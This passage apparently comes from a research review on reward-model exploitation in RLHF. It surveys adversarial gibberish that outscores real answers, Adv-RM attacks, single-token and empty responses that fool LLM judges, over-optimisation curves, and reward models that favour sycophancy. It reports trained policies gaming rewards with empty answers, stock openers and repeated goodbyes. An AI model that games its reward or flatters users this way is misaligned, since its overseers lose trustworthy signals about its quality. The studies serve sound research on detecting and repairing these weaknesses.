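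The Llama-based reward model gave random tokens low scores, even though the strings were as long as the longest outputs the generator could write. If it had scored all nonsense highly, as it might have because it has learned nothing about nonsense, the attack would have shown only that unfamiliar text confuses it, and no search would have been needed. Scrambling alone did not produce high scores either. Before training, the scrambled answers averaged −18.15 under the second method, and about 1% of them beat GPT-5. The high-scoring strings are thus rare exceptions among nonsense text, which the reward model usually scores sensibly, so a developer who tested it on random strings would not find the problem.

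Zhang and colleagues did not show the gibberish to anyone. They assumed that people would recognise it as gibberish, which is hard to doubt, and the size of the scores supports them. Under a literal reading of the Bradley-Terry formula, the gibberish's 26.3-point lead means that raters would choose GPT-5's answer about once in 260 billion comparisons. But if carelessness makes raters pick the answer they like less 1% of the time, no lead above about 4.6 points is justified. At least 21 of the 26 points must then be the reward model's error, whatever people think of the text.

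### From one word to two thousand tokens

The highest-scoring outputs are much more sensible when the search is limited to very short answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies hold roughly 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, including scraps of code and pieces of words. The smallest model gave its highest score, 4.6, to "LOVE". Another ranked "freedom" first and fragments of code among the lowest.

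When the smallest model's answers could be two or three tokens long, an automated search found "LIFE" and "LOVE" with formatting asterisks around them, which scored about 9. For a similar question without the one-word limit, the search found an ungrammatical jumble of friendly words that scored 9.7, though few people would choose it over a plain sentence.

A longer output gives a search more combinations to try. The gibberish written against the Llama-based Skywork model needed its full length to score high. Zhang and colleagues cut outputs from the first scrambling method short and scored the remaining text. Up to 1,792 tokens, it scored below GPT-5's average. The last 256 tokens raised the score from about +7 to more than +30. Training had rewarded only complete outputs, so it did not favor earlier parts that scored well on their own.

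### Finding artifacts by disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, wanted to find bad outputs with high scores without asking people to read each one. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model as the check. It trains a policy on the reward

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the second one and T is the average R₁ for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The constant C makes sure that an output below this threshold always earns less than one above it. The researchers put both models' scores on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

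The attack weights R₂ by λ because two reward models can disagree about an answer that both score highly. For example, an answer with R₁ = 6 and R₂ = 2 has a wider gap between its scores than one with R₁ = 1.5 and R₂ = −2, but the second answer is more likely to be bad. With λ = 10, R₁ − λR₂ is −14 for the first answer and 21.5 for the second. In a test where a large reward model stood in for true quality, equal weights cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

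Disagreement between the two models is a useful sign of low quality only when it is large. In the same kind of test, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for outputs from the attack. The researchers therefore kept only outputs on which the models disagreed far more than usual.

The researchers attacked three leading reward models and found a different weakness in each. Four annotators then compared about 50 pairs of outputs per method, without knowing which method had produced each output. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored its output higher but the annotators judged the other answer better. The last column gives the same measure for a policy that the researchers trained normally, but for three times as long as it took to get the best results.

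| Reward model | Typical high-scoring output | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B | Over-optimised policy, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Repeats the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

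People read the outputs and rejected most of them, which is direct evidence of artifacts. At most 17% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron and 21% of those on Nemotron 340B fooled the annotators, and some of those pairs may have been ties.

On Llama-Nemotron's outputs, Llama 405B as a judge chose the ordinary answer in only 24% of pairs, while human annotators chose it in 83%, so a developer who relied on that judge would have missed most of these artifacts. Part of the gap may come from a stricter rule for LLM judges, which had to give the same verdict with the two answers in either order. The judge and the reward model may also share the weakness, since both come from the Llama family.

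Bukharin and colleagues also found that the attacks hardly transferred between reward models, with some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. However, Adv-RM's search selects against transfer because it rewards outputs that a second reward model scores badly. For the same reason, it tends to discard exploits that fool people. Raters approve of a convincing false citation, so a second reward model fitted to their choices will probably score it highly too, and Adv-RM will give it little reward. The low rate of transfer to people is therefore partly a result of the method and can't be used to estimate how often reward-model exploits in general fool people.

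Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM also misses errors that both reward models share. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that such errors could be common. They compared the ten models' rankings of more than 7,000 things, people and concepts with a human ranking based on 1.8 million choices by website visitors. On average, two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, but a reward model and the human ranking agreed on only about 65%. (These percentages convert the paper's rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.29, ignoring ties.) The comparison is rough, because the visitors saw pictures, answered a differently worded question and did not represent the public. Still, agreement between reward models is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

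### Retraining on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues used their attacks to repair reward models. They paired each adversarial output with a good ordinary answer to the same prompt, labelled the ordinary answer as preferred, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data. Then they trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more pairs than this made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

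With the repaired reward model, RLHF kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as before. The best policy it reached was only slightly better, so the repair mainly delayed the decline. It also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. LLM judges, including Llama 405B, and another reward model measured the policies' quality. Tamber and colleagues add that the study did not test the repaired models against standard attacks, such as swapping words or characters. Adv-RM failed after two rounds, which shows that the repair stopped this search, but other searches might still succeed.

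### Empty answers and single symbols

The artifacts described so far came from deliberate attacks, but others have appeared in ordinary training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that trained a policy on questions with known answers, using a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the policy's response. The run collapsed when the policy began to write only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct.

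The researchers then tested several judges on ten contentless responses, including a blank space, a full stop and a colon, across five sets of questions. They also labelled 500 ordinary responses themselves and measured how well most of the judges matched those labels, using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Contentless responses accepted | Agreement with people on ordinary responses |
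|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 0.91 |
| The same, with added counterexamples | 0.1% | 0.90 |

The 72-billion-parameter judge agreed closely with people on ordinary responses but accepted two thirds of the contentless ones. Claude 4 Sonnet, a closed model, also accepted a blank space on 57.7% of problems in one set of maths questions. For the model in the last row, the researchers added 20,000 training examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled "incorrect". This nearly eliminated the false acceptances, though ordinary training as a judge had already produced most of the improvement over the untrained 7B model.

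Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt also helped. On one set of school arithmetic problems, the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero, but on general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Leaving the question out may have helped because a judge that sees it starts to solve it and then grades its own solution.

A more accurate verifier can be easier to fool. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small model to check maths answers, which raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62% on a difficult test set. When they used it as part of the reward, the policy learned to exploit it, a problem that had not appeared in training with the less accurate original. Verifiers that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool.

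A policy may exploit such a weakness by writing nothing. In one run that *AdvJudge-Zero* describes, the policy began returning empty responses at step 169, and these made up 200 of the judge's 216 wrong approvals over 500 steps. With a hardened judge, only 11 wrong approvals remained, for coherent but incorrect mathematics that a hurried person might also accept.

Newer judges differ widely in how easily they are fooled. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models from 2026 on 471 maths problems, using 14 meaningless or manipulative responses. One model accepted a lone "{" as correct on 84.7% of the problems, while the other accepted no response on more than 1.5% of them. None of these studies asked people to grade empty answers, but a person with the correct answer in front of them would be unlikely to accept one. Most raters in RLHF have no correct answer to compare with, however. The acceptance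 rates also do not carry over to learned reward models, because these judges check correctness instead of predicting preferences.

### Higher grades from judges, the same ratings from people

An artifact can look normal. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* found an artifact in answers that people had no particular reason to reject. Its trained preambles raised an LLM judge's average grade for a small model's answers from 7.29 to 7.93 out of 10. With three judges not used in training, the gain was 0.31 to 0.49 points.

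The researchers asked 16 annotators who knew about such attacks to pick out the manipulated answers. The annotators flagged 14% of the answers written with the preambles and 12% of those from the unattacked model. They caught 95% to 100% of the answers manipulated by four cruder attacks, which add stock phrases or other telltale text.

But people who fail to notice a manipulation don't necessarily like the answer any better. In a separate test, experts rated the answers on the judge's 1–10 scale without knowing which came from the attack. Their average rating was 6.24 with the preambles and 6.22 without, while the judge's scores rose by 0.64 points. So the exploit, which transferred to other LLM judges, did not transfer to these experts. Accuracy on maths and reasoning questions did not improve either, at 44.2% with the preambles and 45.9% without.

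The researchers suspect that the attacked answers got higher grades because they divided their reasoning into paragraphs with clear headings. The experts had instructions to assess correctness and quality, and they rated each answer separately. A casual reader choosing between two answers side by side might respond more to the headings.

### Would ordinary RLHF find these artifacts?

Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty. By a rough calculation, one would have far outweighed the reward gained from gibberish. Suppose the starting model gives each token in a 2,048-token string of gibberish a probability of one in a thousand. The logarithm of the whole string's probability is about −14,100. With β = 0.03, the relatively low value used to train the preambles, a policy that always wrote this string would incur a penalty of about 420 points for a lead of 26. Writing it only occasionally would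 not help, because the gain and the penalty would shrink almost in proportion.

The penalty is much weaker against short exploits. If the starting model answers with the single word "Solution" once in 10,000 attempts, a policy that always gives that answer loses only about 0.28 points to the penalty, less than the one point it earns for each accepted answer. This may be why the artifacts that appeared in ordinary training were openers and empty responses, not long strings of gibberish. With or without a penalty, though, the policy has to try an exploit before it can learn it, and Lyu and colleagues' starting policy almost never did.

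Bukharin and colleagues' over-optimised policies are closer to what a developer would see after training for too long. People agreed that the reward model had chosen the worse answer in only 18% to 24% of pairs, compared with 79% to 100% for the deliberate attacks. In a simulated version of the experiment, the researchers found that many such outputs were good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. In most of the other pairs, the annotators presumably preferred the over-optimised answer or saw no difference, and they may have been right or fooled.

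## What do raters say as optimisation against a reward model increases?

Bukharin and colleagues' annotators judged policies at only one point in training, when the policies were already over-optimised. To find out when high-scoring outputs stop pleasing people, researchers need people to judge a series of policies, from lightly to heavily optimised. This is expensive, so many studies use another model instead of people.

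### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty to control how far each policy could move from its starting point. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with those written by the original posters. They preferred the policies' summaries more often after light optimisation. Under stronger optimisation, they preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually policies with higher reward-model scores won fewer comparisons.

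The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting model, far more than the 14 and 18 of the policies behind the paper's main results. For a post about a broken fridge, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by some swearing and a plea for help. It used much the same template and misspellings for posts about gymnastics and a roommate's rent. The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist, but a labeller can see at a glance that they are bad. Most of their excess score therefore comes from errors in the reward model.

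The pleas for help may have grown out of a reasonable preference. Nearly two thirds of the posts in the dataset came from relationship forums, where people often ask for advice and a good summary may end with their question. The researchers also tested their final reward models on posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. When they added a pointless "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the altered version higher about 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so about 26% of the time. The over-optimised policy was trained against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter model, so the connection is a guess, but optimisation may have amplified a preference for such questions until the results became absurd.

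There is better evidence that reward models amplify a preference for length. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other labellers then chose between the two versions without knowing which had been edited. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. (A table in the paper's appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%.) When the edit lengthened the summary, the rates were 88.6% and 89.2%. The reward model was about as good as people at picking improvements that added text, but it too often preferred the longer version when the improvement was a cut.

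The early rise in approval seems to reflect mostly real improvement in the summaries. Labellers rated the RLHF-trained models higher than the supervised ones for accuracy, coverage and coherence. Longer summaries explained some of the advantage, but after a correction for length, labellers still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. They were also better placed to judge than raters who have to assess a claim about the outside world, because the post was short and on their screen.

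Optimisation also made comparisons harder for the reward model. On pairs of summaries from the larger supervised model, it agreed with an individual labeller 69.7% of the time, and two labellers agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. On pairs from the larger RLHF-trained policy, these rates fell to 62.3% and about 60%. Once a policy stops making obvious mistakes, its outputs differ mainly in ways that people disagree about.

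The researchers also used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Approval peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected summaries by ROUGE than when they used the reward models. When best-of-n and PPO reached the same average reward, labellers judged the results about equally good, even though PPO had moved much further from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. The reward model's score is therefore better than KL divergence for comparing how much optimisation two methods have applied.

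### Crowdworkers and GPT-4

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found the same rise and fall on general instructions, such as requests for explanations and lists. They hired 16 crowdworkers whose judgments had agreed with the researchers' own in a qualifying test. The workers compared pairs of answers from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language model, and the researchers trained a reward model on about 10,000 of these comparisons. Crowdworkers then compared the optimised policies' answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

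The starting model won 44.3% of these comparisons, best-of-1024 won 50.7% and PPO won 55.1%, each with a standard error of just under 2 points. These figures do not come from the ends of the optimisation curves. PPO did best after 40 to 80 of its 390 training steps, after which raters' approval fell. For best-of-n, the best n was around 16, and drawing more samples raised the reward model's scores but not raters' approval.

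The researchers repeated the experiment using GPT-4 instead of crowdworkers to label the training pairs and judge the results. GPT-4's labels from a single prompt matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker's did (66%). Yet GPT-4's approval did not fall as optimisation increased.

Dubois and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how consistent the labels were. A single judgment differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people and 10% of the time for GPT-4. They then built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from several language models and prompts, which raised the rate to 26%, but approval under best-of-n kept rising. It fell when they also reversed 25% of the training labels at random, but not when they reversed 17.5%.

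This experiment helps explain the fall. Labels reversed at random make the reward model less accurate, and optimisation then selects outputs that the model overrates. Random reversals don't favour long answers, confident ones or any other kind, so they can't train the model to repeat a mistake that annotators share. Human disagreement is not purely random, since some people may consistently care about different things, so this may explain only part of the fall with human labels.

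Even if rater approval never falls as optimisation increases, the answers may not be getting better. Suppose raters always preferred the longer of two answers, whatever it contained. A reward model would learn this rule almost perfectly, the policy would write longer and longer answers, and approval would never fall. The more consistent raters' mistakes are, the less likely they are to show up as a drop in approval.

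Human ratings may not rise with optimisation even when GPT-4's ratings do. GPT-4 judged best-of-1024 to be much better than PPO, but the crowdworkers preferred PPO. A PPO policy trained on GPT-4's labels won 50% of comparisons judged by the crowdworkers, compared with 55% for one trained on human labels.

### What the crowdworkers were approving

The policies' answers became much longer, rising from an average of 278 characters for the starting model to 479 for best-of-4, 565 for best-of-16 and 680 for best-of-128. In the training data, people had preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and answers with lists 69% of the time. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so these figures do not prove a bias.

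A comparison with ChatGPT suggests that some of the votes were due to length. In the same test against Davinci003, ChatGPT won only 52.9%, slightly less than the small PPO policy. Dubois and colleagues did not believe their model was really better. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and its answers averaged 333. They thought it had probably lost votes because its answers were so short.

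They were also unsure whether RLHF had made the answers more factual, and they still found invented claims. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the starting model replied that the German people had. After PPO on human labels, the policy wrote a paragraph on the city's history, from a medieval trading post to its division after the Second World War. This answer is far more informative, but it refers to "Mayor Otto von Bismarck", who was chancellor of Germany. A rater could reasonably prefer it without noticing the mistake.

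Longer answers do not explain the later fall in approval, at least for PPO. Its answers got shorter as approval declined, from an average of 683 characters after 40 steps to 624 after 80 and 496 after 200, so the policy must have been exploiting something other than length.

### Curves with a model in place of the raters

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* has the most detailed curves, but they come from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters that plays the part of the raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies and recorded what happened to the gold score. They measured a policy's distance from the starting model as d, the square root of its KL divergence. The gain in gold score, R, then followed these formulas:

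best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the benefit wears off. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it with a run up to n = 60,000.

Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives the distance at which the gold score peaks. For best-of-n it is d = α/(2β), and for reinforcement learning it is d = e^(α/β − 1). Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the first formula can also be written in terms of the number of draws. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives:

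| n | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first ten draws bring most of the benefit, and the curve is nearly flat around its peak, so a developer who measured the curve with a few hundred human judgments per point could easily miss the start of the decline.

Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data reached higher peaks. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but the gap between its proxy score and its gold score was almost the same as for a smaller policy.

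The gold score fell even though the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent. Over-optimisation therefore does not require noisy labels, although it depended on them in AlpacaFarm. The gold experiments used much smaller reward models than AlpacaFarm did (3 million to 3 billion parameters), which may have made more mistakes for the policy to exploit.

These curves measure transfer from one reward model to another, and people could rate the outputs higher or lower than the gold model does. The gold model was trained on human labels, so it probably shares some of the raters' mistakes. If it rewards a false citation and the proxy learns to do the same, the experiment counts the citation as an improvement. The gold model also makes errors that raters don't, and a proxy with a similar architecture may share them. The gold score would then keep rising on outputs that people would reject. The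 paper warns that its results might not carry over to real raters, because reward models may be substantially correlated with each other.

Later work keeps the gold model and varies other parts of the procedure. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) alternates between training the policy and refitting the reward model on new labels. Over-optimisation shrinks over successive rounds, but the improvement levels off after about three.

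Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the height of the peak depends on the number of labels. In their theoretical model, an optimiser with M comparisons and a limit of K on its KL divergence can gain at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the share of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt. The gain depends on whichever is smaller, the amount of optimisation or the information in the labels. If K is far below log(pM), more optimisation can still help. If it is far above, the labels contain too little information to guide the extra search, and the policy risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

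They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, where M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. These peaks rose in line with √(log M), which increases only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when labels were free of noise, and the pattern persisted when the researchers added enough noise to change about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns from more comparisons diminish quickly.

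Aouad and colleagues leave testing the law on human preferences to future work. Even if the law holds for people, "reward" in the formula means whatever the labels measure, including any mistakes the raters share.

### Reactions from users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the raters were users of Meta's AI assistant, who can mark a message with a heart, called a Love reaction. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety. They then gave users one of three policies, which differed only in the weight of the Love score, and collected responses to at least a million prompts for each.

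| Weight of the Love score | Change in Love reactions | Messages containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Approval was still rising at the strongest setting, although the policy had developed an obvious bad habit of ending conversations for no reason and saying goodbye again and again when a user typed gibberish. In the training data, users had often given a heart as they were leaving, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model had learned to give higher scores to a word that accompanied users' approval but didn't cause it.

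The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the rise in hearts. Users gave hearts to about 1,000 in every million messages from the baseline policy and about 1,280 from the most optimised one. The most optimised policy also wrote about 21,000 more messages with "bye" per million. Even if each of these was still twice as likely as average to get a heart, that would add only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the others probably came from the change in tone, which the researchers describe as more positive and bubbly. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The number of hearts cannot show whether a warmer tone makes an answer better in such conversations, because that depends on what the developer wants from them.

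The direction of the curve also depends on the judge. Users' approval rose, but the helpfulness score in the table fell. That score comes from a reward model trained on the preferences of expert annotators.

Optimising in shorter steps may help a developer stay in the range where raters' approval still rises. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) developed 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They collected new data and trained reward models in each round, and tried to keep each update small enough to avoid overfitting. In week-long trials, seven of the eight publicly launched versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Engagement differs from approval, since people may like a reply and still stop chatting. The trials also compared each new version with a baseline, not with the result of one longer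 round of optimisation, so they cannot show how much the short steps helped.

### How to read the curve

If the reward model's score keeps rising while raters' approval falls, the model is getting worse at predicting that approval. The exploits responsible for the fall are therefore mostly artifacts, which fool the reward model but not raters. This fits the earlier prediction that raters should reject more of the exploits that a policy finds late in training. Over-optimised outputs can still contain shared exploits, which fool both. For example, an answer with a convincing false citation can lose votes because the rest of it is badly written.

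The rise is harder to interpret because approval combines true quality with the raters' own errors. The invented best-of-n curve illustrates this if we now treat it as human raters' approval. It peaks at best-of-147 with a gain of 1.00. If the raters make no systematic mistakes, all of this gain is quality. If their errors add 0.2d to the approval of a policy at distance d, the curve is the same, but only 0.60 of the gain at the peak is quality and 0.40 is error.

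In the second case, quality peaks at about best-of-34, well before approval does. More generally, when approval peaks, any change in the raters' error is balanced by an opposite change in quality. If that error is still growing, quality is already falling, so a developer who stops training when approval peaks has stopped too late.

Raters can also approve of each answer but miss faults that build up over many. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, warns that too much RLHF can make a model wordy, sycophantic or rigid even when no reward hacking can be measured. A rater who sees one answer at a time may not notice that the answers all sound the same.

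## Which biases does a reward model share with the people who labelled its data?

An approval rating reflects every feature of an answer at once. To find out which features a reward model and its raters both overrate, researchers give people and reward models the same pairs of answers, written to differ mainly in one feature, and compare their choices.

### Five features, one at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to contain more of a feature, then rewrite the result to contain less of it, and paired the two versions. Both versions had gone through GPT-4o, so other effects of rewriting should largely cancel out. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and took the majority.

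The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. The researchers tested sycophancy with opinionated questions, such as one suggesting that modern art is lazy. The vagueness questions were mostly about research on language technology, and three of the researchers judged the answers because the topic required expertise. The researchers gave the same pairs of answers to four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preferences, and to three LLM judges.

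The study uses two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority prefer different versions

| Feature | People's skew | Reward models' skew |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | About 90% | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly lower than people's |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
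| Vagueness | Much lower than the models' | About 61% |

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was about 15% for structure and over 50% for jargon and vagueness. The average correlation between a judge's choices and how much more of the feature one answer contained was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. People therefore tended slightly to choose the answer with less of the feature, while reward models tended to choose the one with more.

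People preferred structure as much as the reward models did, and this shared preference explains most of their agreement. Two judges who each independently chose the structured version 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs.

A similar bias in reward models and people does not prove that an output that exploits the model will also fool people. Reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but often on different pairs. They disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs, while unrelated choices would have led to disagreement on about 50%.

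Some of this disagreement arises because the human raters disagreed with each other. The researchers scored agreement among three raters by counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. The average was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, while three people flipping coins would average 75%. The comparison is rough because raters could also declare a tie, but no reward model could have matched such votes closely. Agreement was higher for vagueness, at 85.7%, so noise does not explain the models' errors there well. However, the three raters for vagueness knew what the study was looking for.

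In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied an older, small reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. The reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the dataset's pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, judging helpfulness and harmlessness, agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training on them, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked wrongly both times. Some of the reward model's apparent errors may therefore be doubtful labels, although the two models could also share a mistake.

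LLM judges differed from people on sycophancy far more than reward models did, choosing the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time. A policy trained against one could therefore earn reward for flattery that people do not want. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a small effect of this kind in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They trained a small Llama model against an LLM judge whose rubric emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed with users inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained with a rubric that suppressed those values. They had deliberately chosen values likely to have this effect.

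Written rules against sycophancy do not always keep it out of AI labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of a Gemma model, which had judged answers by Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the reward model gave extra reward for it. When the labels came from a Qwen model, sycophancy had almost no effect on the reward, and when they came from GPT-OSS, it lowered the reward.

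### Persuasive agreement with a mistaken user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested cases where the user was factually wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that brown sugar is healthier than white, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They prepared three types of answer: a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right", a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive argument that the user was right.

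The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood higher than the correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, comparing the falsehood only with the explained correction. They also tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

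The 95% figure is weak evidence about whether outputs that fool the reward model also fool people, because no rater made that comparison, and people might also prefer a full paragraph to one dismissive line. The corrections that came with explanations are a fairer test, and both the reward model and the crowdworkers did worse on them when the misconceptions were harder. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and were told not to look anything up, so they were probably swayed by convincing arguments rather than by the pleasure of being agreed with.

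To test how this weakness affects selection, Sharma and colleagues told a model to write deceptive answers and had the reward model pick the best of 4,096. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal judge, which always picks a truthful answer if there is one, would have reduced this to about 25%. When the policy was not told to deceive, best-of-32 selection reduced two forms of sycophancy, including repeating a user's mistake, but reinforcement learning for Claude 2 increased two forms.

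Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause of sycophancy in human labels. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF by 23 features, then used these features to predict which answer the crowdworkers had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

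Agreement is often the right response, but this early analysis could not account for that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an LLM to grade 41,783 examples from three datasets of human preferences and record whether the user's claim was valid. In a check, the LLM matched the majority of human graders on 92% of examples. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

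| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, people only slightly favoured answers that agreed with the user, and partly for good reason. But when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement. Community Alignment's annotators, who came from five countries, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. Agreeing with these claims could therefore fool both a reward model fitted to the Arena votes and the Arena voters themselves, but might not fool the Community Alignment annotators.

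Shapira and colleagues suggest that such differences may arise when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share a misconception in the prompt and vote for the answer that agrees with it. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test this explanation.

Movva and colleagues, in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that Reddit users like jokes and informality, while HH-RLHF's annotators dislike them. A reward model trained on one group's ratings may look biased when another group judges the same answers.

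Reward models often favour agreement with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions about which the user held a false belief. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made the answers to these questions more sycophantic and the answers to the other questions less so. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), after ranking the answers to general-knowledge questions correctly, five reward models switched to a user's wrong suggestion 22% to 55% of the time, depending on the model.

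### Confident mistakes

Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers could read the correction next to the falsehood, but those in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had to find mistakes for themselves. Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to answer cautiously or with authority, or gave no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of roughly 60 answers for each tone.

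| Tone | Answers in which crowdworkers marked factual errors | Answers in which researchers marked factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

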